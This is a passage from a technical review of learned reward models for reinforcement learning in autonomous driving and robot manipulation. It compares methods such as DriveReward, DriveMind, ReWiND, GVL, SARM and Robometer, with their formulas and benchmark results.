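Çakar and colleagues present RELACS as a way to scale reinforcement learning to real driving, but neither they nor Yang and colleagues report training a policy on their reward. Their tests show that the scores can rank recorded clips or pick between two plans. A policy in training would produce behaviour not covered by those clips and plans, and would increasingly favour whatever the network overrates. For example, RELACS scores the worst COCA clips too high, so a policy trained on it could learn to drive in similar ways.

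ReSim is also slow, taking two minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to generate one four-second video. At that speed, comparing 64 candidate plans would take more than two hours on one GPU, and generating a million training videos would take almost four years. The researchers suggest using fewer generation steps or training a smaller model to imitate the large one. Yang and colleagues released ReSim's training and inference code in May 2026, but their release plan covers the world model and does not mention Video2Reward.

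*AD-R1* (2025) does train a driving policy, using a world model that predicts which parts of the surrounding space are occupied instead of generating video. It reports the same optimism in this model as in video models, and adds synthetic failures to the model's training data before training the policy.

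## Driving rewards trained on real logs, and their privileged labels

Training on recorded traffic avoids the gap between simulated and real streets, but a log contains only one path per scene, usually a good one. To build the training data for DriveReward, Chen and colleagues took scenes from the NAVSIM training set, added other paths the car could have taken, and labelled each path. Because only the car's path changes, they didn't need to generate any video.

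### Where the paths and labels come from

Each scene gets candidate paths from three sources. The first is the path the human driver took. The second is a set of stored trajectories, retrieved because they fit the car's current motion. These were not planned for this scene, so a left turn from another junction may lead into a wall. The third is the output of driving planners, included because a reward for training planners has to detect the mistakes that planners make.

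The rule-based scorer then computes the five parts of the PDM score for every path. Chen and colleagues add two further labels:

- Command following is 1 if the path ends within a set sideways distance of where the human driver ended up, and 0 otherwise. Without it, a plan that drives safely straight on at a fork can score well even though the route goes right. About 30 per cent of the paths fail this check.
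- Legality is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, assigns this grade.

A program draws hints on the camera image to help Qwen3.5. A green line shows the path, red dots mark collisions and magenta dots mark places where the car leaves the road. Boxes surround the vehicles and road edges involved. Qwen3.5 also receives the scores already computed and explains them, so the legality grade is the only one it assigns itself. The hints help least with that grade, since none of them marks a traffic light or a solid line.

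The collision labels depend on the future as well as on maps and object boxes, because the scorer replays what other road users did over the next four seconds. The camera image cannot show this. If two recordings had nearly identical images, but a van ahead turned off in one and braked in the other, the same path could score 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A model that sees only the image could not predict both scores correctly.

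### How well a small model predicts the labels

The reward model has about a billion parameters and takes the front image as input, without the hints. It generates a short analysis and then the scores. During training, it also learns to match the features of VGGT, a pretrained model of 3D geometry, which should help it detect where the road ends.

Chen and colleagues tested it on 5,000 samples from the NAVSIM test set. They compared it with six general-purpose VLMs that had no training on this task, and with a plain 1B model fine-tuned on the same data.

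| | Untrained VLMs (2B–8B) | Plain 1B model, fine-tuned | DriveReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision accuracy | 29.6–64.2% | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| Drivable-area accuracy | 59.3–63.9% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Command-following accuracy | 63.8–80.1% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| Legality accuracy | 59.3–80.6% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| Average error in progress (0 to 1) | 0.55–0.62 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

All six untrained models estimated progress less accurately than a constant guess of 0.5, which can never be wrong by more than 0.5. They were small models, however, and much larger ones might do better.

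DriveReward's two highest accuracies, for command following and legality, are its least informative. The command-following label depends on where the human driver ended up. The model is never shown this, but it predicts the label almost perfectly, presumably because most failures are obvious from the command and the path alone, such as a straight path after "Turn left". Violations of the legality rules are rare, so a model that called everything legal would also score well. The legality labels also come from Qwen3.5, so the 97.6 per cent accuracy measures agreement with another model.

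Collisions and road edges matter most, because either one can reduce the PDM score to zero. DriveReward gets each wrong on about one path in five. It gets at least one wrong on 19 to 38 per cent of paths, depending on how much the errors overlap.

When Chen and colleagues removed the written analysis from the training data, collision accuracy fell to 71.3 per cent and the error in progress rose to 0.42. This is somewhat surprising, since Qwen3.5 already had the scores when it wrote the analysis. Learning to describe where a path goes wrong apparently helps the small model find the fault on its own.

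### Training on the predicted score

Chen and colleagues then used the predicted PDM score as the reward for reinforcement learning. They trained three planners and tested them on NAVSIM. They also trained a planner for Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on the CARLA simulator, where other traffic reacts and the car's errors can accumulate.

| Planner and test | Before | Trained on predicted score | Trained on rule-based score |
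|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, PDM score | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3-8B, PDM score | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| DiffusionDriveV2, PDM score | 89.1 | 90.7 | – |
| InternVL3-8B, Bench2Drive driving score | 40.2 | 51.4 | 55.0 |

The learned reward produced slightly more than half as much improvement as the rule-based reward on NAVSIM and about three quarters as much on Bench2Drive, which is a good result given how many errors the model makes on individual paths.

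The two rewards also affected the subscores differently. For the 8B planner on NAVSIM, the rule-based reward raised the progress subscore from 79.4 to 84.7, but the collision subscore fell from 98.3 to 97.9 and the time-to-collision subscore from 94.8 to 93.6. The learned reward raised progress only to 80.9, and raised the collision and time-to-collision subscores by 0.1 each. Part of the learned reward's shortfall therefore comes from more cautious driving, which many passengers would prefer.

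On Bench2Drive, the share of successful runs rose from 14.5 to 20.8 per cent with the learned reward and to 25.0 per cent with the rule-based one. The reward model was trained only on real footage, so it transferred from real streets to simulated ones, the reverse of what RELACS attempts. But the comfort score fell from 42.9 to 19.2 with the learned reward and to 14.8 with the rule-based one. Nearly every plan passes the comfort check in the PDM score, so neither reward gives a policy much reason to drive smoothly. The planner was also weak to begin with. A survey by Yang and colleagues lists a system with a driving score of 89.7 on this benchmark, and it is unclear how much DriveReward would help a planner that good.

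Adding the predicted command-following and legality scores to the rule-based reward, each with a weight of 2, raised the Bench2Drive driving score further, from 55.0 to 57.1. On NAVSIM, the same addition changed the PDM score by 0 to 0.6 points.

DriveReward was much less useful for choosing among plans. When the planner AdaThinkDrive proposed four paths per scene, always picking the best would have raised its PDM score from 90.3 to 93.0. DriveReward's choices raised it to 90.5, less than a tenth of the possible gain. The paths it chose made more progress, but the collision subscore fell from 98.4 to 98.0. A good planner's four proposals are probably much alike, so choosing among them takes more precision than the reward model has. In training, random errors can average out over many paths.

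IRL-VLA also trains a network to stand in for a rule-based driving score. According to Yang and colleagues, a lightweight "reward world model" learns from labels based on the extended PDM score. The driving policy then trains on its output with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Despite the "IRL" in the name, rules produce these labels. The extended score already covers traffic lights and driving direction, so IRL-VLA can learn about red lights from recorded labels, whereas DriveReward relies on Qwen3.5's judgement. Both systems inherit any trade-offs and omissions in the formula they learn from.

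### Rewards from image-text similarity

Some driving rewards need no scored paths at all. They use CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a program can measure how well a picture matches a description. DriveMind, by Wasif and colleagues, starts from the reward

r = ½·cos(image, "no collisions occur") − ½·cos(image, "the car is about to crash")

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two lists. The image is a bird's-eye view in which colours show the type of each object. When the view differs enough from recent ones, a small VLM writes a new pair of sentences to suit the scene.

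A fixed pair of sentences cannot distinguish a pedestrian waiting on the pavement from one stepping into the road. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, therefore add a second signal. An object detector watches the front camera for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals. When it finds one, the VLM Qwen3-VL looks at recent frames and writes a sentence such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". The better the image matches that sentence, the lower the score. The combined score s then sets a target speed:

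target speed = top speed × (s + 0.1) / 0.3

with the fraction limited to between 0 and 1. A score of 0.05 gives half the top speed, and a score of −0.04 gives a fifth of it. The reward is high if the car drives close to the target speed and also stays centred in its lane, aligned with the road and stable.

Both systems still depend heavily on these hand-coded terms. Without them, DriveMind averaged 0.58 km/h and never completed a run. Without the similarity term, it still succeeded in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 97 per cent for the full system. Four older methods that relied on image-text similarity alone averaged less than 1 km/h in both groups' tests and had no successes. Such methods can reward a parked car, because a picture of an empty road matches "no collisions occur" equally well whether or not the car is moving.

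VLMs are also slow. Huang and colleagues report that a VLM takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer, while a car needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds. They therefore use the VLM only in training. The car collects experience at full speed, and a separate process adds the rewards afterwards, at about one VLM call per second.

When Huang and colleagues removed the detector and queried the VLM, Qwen3-VL, about every frame, the policy's success rate fell from 57 to 30 per cent. They attribute the drop to imaginary hazards in the VLM's answers, such as "A vehicle might suddenly appear" on a clear road, and to rewards that arrived too late to match the current policy. They trained this variant only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

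The 57 per cent comes from ten test routes in the town used for training. VLM-RL, the group's earlier method with fixed sentences, succeeded in 40 per cent of runs there. The new method also had a lower average speed at impact, at 1.75 km/h compared with 10.09. In four unfamiliar towns, its success rate averaged 5.8 per cent, below both VLM-RL (6.8 per cent) and a hand-coded reward for smooth driving (14.3 per cent). Its collisions were still the slowest of the three.

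These success rates are not comparable with DriveMind's 97 per cent because the tests used different traffic. In Wasif and colleagues' tests, where the only other traffic was vehicles, VLM-RL succeeded in 93 per cent of runs. Huang and colleagues' tests also included pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles.

Wasif and colleagues also computed the similarity reward on 10,000 real dashcam frames, after converting them to bird's-eye views. The average was 0.118, close to the 0.130 in CARLA, but 22.6 per cent of the real frames had a negative reward, compared with 12.0 per cent in CARLA. The similar averages suggest that the reward does not break down on real images, but they are not evidence that it is correct, because nobody had labelled the frames as good or bad driving.

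### Three places where privileged information enters

A system can use privileged information as input to the reward, in the labels used to train the reward, or in the metric used to evaluate the resulting policy. Claims that a reward doesn't use privileged information are usually about only one of these three uses.

| Reward | Input to the reward | Labels for training the reward | Test of the policy |
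|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based PDM score | Map, object boxes, other road users' later movements | None needed | The same formula |
| DriveReward | Front image, car's motion, command, path | Rule-based scores, plus a VLM's legality grades | PDM score, Bench2Drive |
| DriveMind | Bird's-eye view with object types, lane position, heading | No driving scores | Simulator's record of collisions and routes |
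| DriveVLM-RL | The same, plus the front camera | No driving scores | Simulator's record of collisions and routes |

DriveReward removes privileged information from the input only, as do the simulator-trained video rewards, RELACS and ReSim. IRL-VLA likewise keeps it in the labels.

The two similarity rewards avoid privileged labels but use privileged inputs. In DriveVLM-RL, the policy's main input is a bird's-eye view drawn from CARLA's own object labels. Removing the VLM after training eliminates its delay, but a real car would still need another source for this view. A segmentation model can estimate the view from camera images, as Wasif and colleagues did for the dashcam frames, but they warn that its errors would distort the reward.

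All of these systems are tested with privileged information, which is reasonable because a test should use the best available record of what happened. A problem arises only when the labels and the test share a formula, as in DriveReward's NAVSIM results. For example, the original PDM score does not cover driving against traffic, so a policy that learned to do this would lose no points for it. Bench2Drive is better evidence because it measures driving differently.

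### A privileged reward compared with the true goal

Even a perfect copy of a privileged score can be the wrong thing to optimise. Khanzada and Kwon studied this in CARLA with two tasks, following a lane to a destination and overtaking a slower car.

The "teacher" learned from a dense reward computed from the simulator's state. For lane following, this reward penalised distance from the lane centre, heading errors, stalling and collisions, and rewarded a speed of about 20 km/h and progress toward the goal. The true reward was much simpler, with 1 for arriving within 2 metres of the destination without a collision and 0 otherwise. In the overtaking task, the true reward was 1 for a successful overtake.

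A "student" then trained only on the true goal, with some help from the teacher. Both agents use a world model that compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts the next one. Training pulled the student's internal states and predictions toward the teacher's, but the student never copied the teacher's actions or its estimates of future reward. This was meant to transfer what the teacher had learned about how the scene changes, but not its preferences.

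The table gives the share of runs in which the car reached the goal without a collision, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Lane following, training routes | Lane following, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense privileged reward (teacher) | 69.5% | 40.3% | 95.3% | 0.2% |
| True goal only | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| True goal, with hindsight relabelling | 66.3% | 45.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
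| True goal, with teacher's world model (student) | 92.5% | 49.5% | 93.2% | 6.2% |

Hindsight relabelling turns some failures into successes by pretending that a place the car happened to reach was its goal all along.

The student had a higher success rate than the teacher in three of the four columns. The exception was overtaking on the training routes, where the teacher reached the goal in 95.3 per cent of runs but completed the overtake in only 71.2 per cent, while the student completed it in 93.3 per cent. The dense reward included a bonus of 200 for overtaking but also rewarded progress and speed, and the teacher evidently learned to reach the goal without always overtaking.

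The dense reward was still essential, because an agent trained on the true goal alone almost never reached it and so had hardly any successes to learn from. Khanzada and Kwon's results support using a privileged reward to teach a model how the world behaves, then replacing that reward before training the final policy.

These results are weaker evidence that the dense reward caused the poor performance on new overtaking routes. The student succeeded 27 times as often as the teacher there, but its success rate also fell sharply, from 93 to 6 per cent, and it had about 27 collisions per kilometre. A lack of variety in the training routes therefore probably matters more than the reward. The student also benefited from two rounds of training, its own and the teacher's. Training a second agent with the same help but the dense reward would have shown how much of the improvement came from changing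 the reward.

The teacher and the student also both see the road from a virtual camera 20 metres above the car, with every object's type marked. Khanzada and Kwon do not count this as privileged information because both agents have it, but no ordinary car has such a view.

### Human ratings as labels

People can also supply the labels, since they can recognise an awkward lane change without a map. According to Yang and colleagues, DriveCritic trains a VLM evaluator on pairs of driving behaviours that people have compared. The evaluator's scores can also be used to choose among a planner's proposals.

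At half a minute each, one person could rate all of the roughly 200,000 samples in DriveReward's dataset in about 1,700 hours, which is only about a year of full-time work. But a planner that trains on the ratings will start to produce new kinds of paths, and people would have to rate some of those too.

Chen and colleagues object that preferences alone are not enough to evaluate driving, which has explicit standards such as avoiding collisions. This is a good argument for keeping the rules, but it does not show that they can replace human judgement about matters like courtesy or timing. A reward could combine rules and human judgement.

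Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset includes a Rater Feedback Score, which is based on people's ratings of driving. The survey reports scores for four systems, ranging from 7.56 to 7.99. The highest-scoring system also had the smallest average distance from the reference path, and the lowest-scoring system had the largest. Four systems are too few to establish a pattern, but ratings are worth collecting mainly where they differ from the results of a simple comparison to the expert's path.

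Safety drivers also provide human judgements when they take over from the car. TakeAD, another method in the survey, turns these takeovers into pairs of better and worse behaviour. Like many preference methods, it trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model that others could reuse to score new driving.

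## Manipulation rewards from task progress in successful videos

To label a driving log, someone has to supply a map, a simulator or a human rater. A recording of a robot completing a task can be its own source of labels. If the recording has T frames, frame t gets the progress label

y_t = t/T

so the fifth of ten frames gets 0.5 and the last gets 1. A program can add this label to any number of successful recordings without anyone watching them, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe this kind of temporal ordering as the most common source of fully automatic progress labels. It assumes that later frames are closer to completion and that progress is steady.

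### Distance to a goal image

In an early approach, the user specifies the task with a picture of the finished result. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an image encoder φ to measure how close a camera frame is to that picture. Their method, VIP, takes two consecutive camera frames and a goal image g, and returns

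r_t = ‖φ(o_t) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o_{t+1}) − φ(g)‖

If the distance to the goal falls from 5.0 to 4.6 in one step, the reward is 0.4.

VIP was trained on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. It treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and subtracts 1 point for every frame before it, so the distance to the goal comes to reflect how many steps remain. Its supervision therefore also comes from time. But VIP scores each frame by its appearance, so the reward can turn negative if an open drawer starts to close.

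In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera angles, a planner tried action sequences and chose those with high VIP rewards. It completed about 30 per cent of the tasks, and 44 per cent when it could try more sequences. With other encoders, trying more sequences often made results worse, because the planner found sequences that scored well without advancing the task.

On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues used about 20 demonstrations per task and weighted each recorded step by exp(τ·r_t), where τ sets how strongly the reward r_t counts, so the policy imitated high-reward steps more closely. With the same encoder, replacing equal weights with these reward-based weights raised success over ten attempts from 50 to 100 per cent for closing a drawer, from 50 to 90 for pushing a bottle, from 10 to 60 for placing a melon and from 20 to 90 for folding a towel. With an encoder trained only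 on the robot's own demonstrations, the policy failed at all four tasks, so the human videos were essential.

### Value-order correlation

Researchers rarely have true progress values to test a score against. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, proposed a test that needs none, and it has become the usual one. *Value-order correlation* (VOC) measures how well the order of the predicted scores matches the order of the frames in a successful video. It is a rank correlation, like those used to test RELACS. If no two scores are equal, its value is

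VOC = 1 − 6·Σ d_t² / (T·(T² − 1))

where d_t is the difference between a frame's position in time and its position when the frames are ranked by score. Suppose five frames receive the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The second and third frames are each one place out of order, so VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

This version measures only the order of the scores, so scores that rose only from 0.01 to 0.05 would also get 1, as would scores that increased with time regardless of what the video showed. Ma and colleagues also note that the test suits tasks with a single correct order of frames, which excludes many wiping and stirring tasks.

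### Rating shuffled frames

The same researchers introduced a reward called Generative Value Learning (GVL), which requires no training on robot data. A VLM, originally Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives an instruction and 30 frames from a video and returns a completion percentage for each frame. When the frames were in order, the VLM tended to return steadily rising numbers whether or not the attempt went well. GVL therefore shuffles them, so the VLM has to rely on what each frame shows. GVL still marks the first frame as the starting point, because many videos also make sense backwards. For example, a video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing when played in reverse.

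The VLM can also refer to its earlier answers, which helps keep the percentages consistent. When the researchers asked about one frame at a time, the average VOC on a set of single-arm demonstrations fell from 0.74 to −0.08. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, GVL's median VOC was 0.12, but one worked example in the prompt raised it to 0.37.

Ma and colleagues then used the percentages to weight recorded actions, much as VIP does, and trained policies for seven real two-armed tasks. The weighting helped on four tasks, made no difference on one and hurt on two. The average success rate was about 57 per cent with the weights and 54 per cent without, a small gain given ten trials per task. The two tasks that got worse also had the lowest VOC, so low VOC was a useful warning here, although high VOC is weak evidence that a reward is good. For opening a drawer, VOC was 0.09 and successes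 fell from six to four out of ten, because the overhead camera didn't show the drawer in enough detail.

Newer VLMs can replace Gemini 1.5 Pro in GVL without other changes. Liang, Lin and colleagues ran GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash on real robot attempts. It detected 42 per cent of the moments when task progress fell, but only about one in six of its detections was correct. OpenGVL turns the shuffled-frame task into a benchmark for VLMs. TOPReward prompts a VLM to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score.

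### Regression with rewound clips

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict t/T directly. The network receives an instruction z and the frames so far, and returns a progress score between 0 and 1. Successful demonstrations alone would only teach it to raise the score, so the researchers also made artificial failures. To make one, a program keeps a video up to a frame i, then adds the previous k frames in reverse order. A clip of a robot grasping a cup then looks roughly as if the robot grasped the cup and lost it.

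The full loss is L_progress + L_rewind, where

L_progress = Σ_{t=1…T} (R(o_{1:t}, z) − t/T)² + Σ_{t=1…T} R(o′_{1:t}, z)²

L_rewind = Σ_{t=1…i} (R(o_{1:t}, z) − t/T)² + Σ_{t=1…k} (R([o_{1:i}, o_{i−1:i−t}], z) − (i − t)/T)²

In L_progress, the first sum fits the score to the time label. The second pushes the score for o′, a video of a different task, towards zero, so that the score depends on the instruction. In L_rewind, the last sum makes the score fall as the video runs backwards.

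The network receives a position marker for the first frame only, because with a marker on every frame it could predict progress from the frame number alone. The training data combined about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks with about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data.

Zhang and colleagues used ReWiND's score as a reward for a real two-armed robot. An hour of reinforcement learning raised the robot's average success rate on five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent. With VLC, an earlier model trained to give later frames higher scores, the success rate rose from 8 to 10 per cent. On eight unfamiliar simulated tasks, ReWiND reached 79 per cent, about twice VLC's result.

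In these experiments, the policy received a separate success signal, which a person provided on the real robot. Success added a bonus to the reward and ended the attempt, so the network did not have to recognise success on its own. ReWiND gives the progress score as a reward at every step, so without a large enough bonus it would have the same flaw as the first hand-coded drawer reward.

The researchers also tested how well different versions of the network ranked failures, near misses and successes from simulated policies:

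| Version | Correlation with time, unfamiliar demonstrations | Correct ranking of failures, near misses and successes |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewound clips | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position marker on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Both columns are rank correlations. Rewinding clearly helps with failures. The model in the last row has the highest correlation with time (VOC) but ranks attempts less well than ReWiND, so choosing a reward model by VOC alone could mean choosing a worse one.

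### A drawer knocked shut

Suppose a robot has ten frames to open a drawer. In a clean demonstration, it reaches the handle by frame 2, has the drawer fully open at frame 6, and then lets go and withdraws. A second run is the same through frame 6, but then the robot's elbow knocks the drawer shut.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far open the drawer is, second run | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
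| t/T label, either run | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Label for the clean run, rewound from frame 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the second run, the time label is 0.6 when the drawer is fully open and 1 when it has been knocked shut. A dataset of successes would normally leave this run out, so the model would have no example of an open drawer being knocked shut. If the robot reopened the drawer before the end, the run would count as a success and stay in the dataset, with the knock labelled as progress.

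VOC can't reveal the problem either. A model that measured the drawer perfectly would have a VOC of about −0.20 on the second run. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) therefore computes VOC only on clean successes and separately tests whether the score drops and recovers around a retry.

The rewound clip teaches the network that the score should fall when the drawer closes. However, the clip shows the hand holding the handle and easing the drawer shut at the same speed it opened, whereas in the accident the hand is elsewhere and the drawer shuts within one frame. Similarly, a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the hand lowering it gently to the table, while a cup that slips falls freely and may bounce or roll. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a real setback unfolds forward in time.

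The gap is wider for irreversible actions. A rewound video of a robot successfully pouring nuts onto a plate shows them flying back into the cup, never landing beside the plate. When Tian and colleagues tested ReWiND and GVL on a real spill, both scores kept rising as the nuts missed the plate.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound clips are physically implausible, but argue that this should be harmless because such sequences won't occur when the robot runs. They may be right about those clips, but the argument doesn't apply to real failures that no rewound clip resembles.

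### Pauses and necessary detours

If a demonstrator pauses for two seconds in a ten-second recording, the label rises by 0.2 even though nothing in the scene changes. The frames at the start and end of the pause may look identical but have different labels, such as 0.4 and 0.6. A model that receives one frame at a time can do no better than predict 0.5 for both, while one that receives the whole history can fit both labels by counting frames, so training pushes it towards measuring time.

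Detours are harder to score. A robot with a poor grip on the handle may need to let go, move back and try again. The time label gives this useful detour the same credit as aimless movement in any run that eventually succeeds. A distance to a goal image can wrongly penalize the detour, as Liang, Lin and colleagues note, because moving back makes the scene look less like the goal. Rewinding may also teach the network to lower its score even when letting go is the right move, because a grasp in reverse looks like a hand letting go.

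Some newer methods use progress labels that can stay level or fall. World Value Models, for example, repeats or reverses stretches of video and changes the labels to match. Other methods train on real failures.

### Stage-by-stage progress

Time labels are especially poor for long tasks whose steps vary in length. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied T-shirt folding in *SARM*, where flattening the shirt can take a few movements or many. With t/T, a fully flattened shirt could be labeled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

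Their solution is to have people mark where each stage begins and ends. A program then computes ᾱ_k, the average share of a demonstration that stage k takes up. If stage k runs from frame s_k to frame e_k, a frame t within it gets the label

y_t = ᾱ_1 + … + ᾱ_{k−1} + ᾱ_k · (t − s_k) / (e_k − s_k)

Suppose there are two stages, flattening and folding. One person spends 20 of 100 seconds on flattening and another spends 240 of 300. Under t/T, the flattened shirt gets 0.2 in the first recording and 0.8 in the second. Flattening takes up 0.5 of the recording on average, so under SARM's labels the flattened shirt gets 0.5 in both.

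SARM takes recent camera frames and the positions of the robot's joints. One network estimates the stage, and a second uses that estimate to predict progress within it. Chen and colleagues tested SARM on 36 real folding attempts, which they had labelled as 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. It classified 35 correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND. SARM also trains on rewound frames. Without them it classified only 30 correctly, but its error on human demonstrations barely changed (0.008 instead of 0.009), so a test on demonstrations alone would have missed the benefit of rewinding.

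The researchers then used SARM to train a folding policy on 200 hours of demonstrations of mixed quality. For each short sequence of actions, they computed how much the predicted progress changed. They gave full weight to sequences with a large rise, partial weight to those with a small rise, and no weight to those with a fall. All the policies started from the same pretrained robot model.

| Training method | Folding a flat shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
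|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All demonstrations, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The improvement over equal weights is clear, but the size of SARM's lead over ReWiND is somewhat uncertain after 12 trials. Keeping only the fast demonstrations helped with flat shirts but not crumpled ones, perhaps because the fast demonstrations tended to be those where the shirt needed little flattening.

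Within each stage, the label still rises with time, so a pause or small slip counts as progress. The researchers left out recordings with serious mistakes. Each new task also requires its own stages and people to mark them.

*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with 21 actions that many tasks share, such as pulling and pouring. One network recognises the current action, and a second uses it to help predict −(T − t)/T, the negative of the share of time remaining. This equals t/T − 1, which is the original time label shifted down by 1. The recognised action gives the second network more context, but the label again assumes steady progress.

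SARM2 still worked well as a training reward. Starting from policies trained on demonstrations, the robot practised for three rounds while SARM2 scored its attempts. Successes rose from 7 to 12 out of 12 for folding flat shorts, and from 10 to 18 out of 20 for cleaning a whiteboard. When the only reward was success or failure at the end, the robot succeeded 7 times at folding and 11 times at cleaning. With a version of Robometer fine-tuned on the same data, it succeeded 10 and 13 times. To adapt the reward models to the robot's behaviour, people had first annotated about 100 of its own attempts, so these gains did not come from successful videos alone.

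## Learning from failed and suboptimal robot trajectories

Recordings of successful runs contain few examples of behavior that a reward model should score low. Tian and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing three reward models with human judges on real runs from RoboArena. In that project, evaluators at several sites give a robot a task, try several policies from similar starting positions and score each run from 0 to 100. The comparison covered 723 tasks, with two to six runs of each.

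Tian and colleagues tested ReWiND, the small network trained on t/T labels; GVL, with GPT-5 rating the shuffled frames; and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM fine-tuned to estimate progress that also receives a picture of the finished task. For every pair of runs with different human scores, they checked whether each model gave the better run the higher total reward. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.72 to 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 0.6s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position, and only 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

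In one of the group's own recordings, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models still give the attempt high scores. Progress labels cover only whether the hands reach the lid and the lid moves towards the table, and both happened here.

The figures for difficult tasks are less certain because the test had 427 pick-and-place tasks but only 47 with tools and 30 with pouring. Summing the rewards may also explain some of the disagreement. Over ten frames, a run that jumps from 0 to 0.6 at the third frame and then stalls totals 4.8, while a run that stays at 0.3 for eight frames and then finishes the task totals 4.4.

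Tian and colleagues argue that the lack of force and grip information in camera images can't fully explain the errors, because people can judge these runs without force sensors. They are responding to the objection that, without this information, no amount of data would fix the errors.

### Showing a model what failure looks like

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of the failures, which another language model had condensed from the evaluators' comments, made little difference. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks but not on the hardest ones. Typical failures on the simple tasks are missing a grasp or picking the wrong object.

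Pouring and tool use improved by about 10 per cent when the examples also included a score for every frame. No such scores existed, so the researchers had GVL score both runs of a pair ten times, kept an answer that ranked the pair as the human had, and used its scores for the worse run as the example. With these examples, GVL's score dropped sharply when a robot let go of a whiteboard wiper, which it had not done with the other kinds of example.

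GPT-5's training data presumably included plenty of accidents, so these results suggest that general exposure to failure is a poor substitute for examples of robots failing at the task in question. However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples of a dropped wiper would help a model detect a dropped spoon.

### Learning from comparisons

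Scoring every frame of a failed run is slow and partly arbitrary, but a judge can often easily say which of two runs went better. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between a model's scores for runs A and B into a predicted probability P that A is better. When the judge has chosen A, training adjusts the model to reduce −ln P.

Suppose an arm opens a drawer by 40 millimetres in run A and by 10 in run B, but an untrained network gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. The predicted probability P that A is better is 0.27, and the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, each with a strength of 1 − P = 0.73. If one update moves the scores by that amount, they become 1.73 and 1.27, and P rises to 0.61. The strength decreases as the ranking becomes correct, falling to 0.05 when A leads by 3 points.

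In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues used this loss in T-REX, a method that learns from ranked, imperfect demonstrations. They defined each run's score as the sum of the rewards for its frames:

u = r(o_1) + r(o_2) + … + r(o_T)

Rankings of whole runs can train a reward for individual frames, and that reward can favour better performance than the demonstrator achieved. Suppose a robot must open a drawer by 54 millimetres to succeed, and three demonstrations open it by 10, 25 and 40. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes these runs likely, so the reward it learns is unlikely to favour opening the drawer further. Ranking the runs from worst to best suggests that a wider opening is better, and a reward that follows this trend gives 54 millimetres a higher score than any opening in the demonstrations.

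On Atari games and simulated control tasks, policies trained with T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. But this extrapolation depends on the network learning the right trend. If the better demonstrations were also longer, a reward for taking more time would fit the ranking equally well.

### Robometer

T-REX learns a separate reward for each task, while Robometer applies comparisons to many tasks and robots at once. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues assembled just over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people in kitchens. The count sometimes includes several camera views of the same run. About 140,000 of the trajectories come from collections that include failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated.

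During training, the network receives an instruction and two videos. Each video has eight frames, so the network can't use length as a sign of quality. The network is a pretrained VLM with four billion parameters, and the researchers train it on the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success

- The *progress loss* fits the score at each frame of a successful run to t/T. The network predicts probabilities for ten levels of progress, and their weighted average is the score. Failed runs usually have no progress labels.
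- The *preference loss* is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the better of the two videos.
- The *success loss* trains a separate output to indicate, at each frame, whether the task is done.

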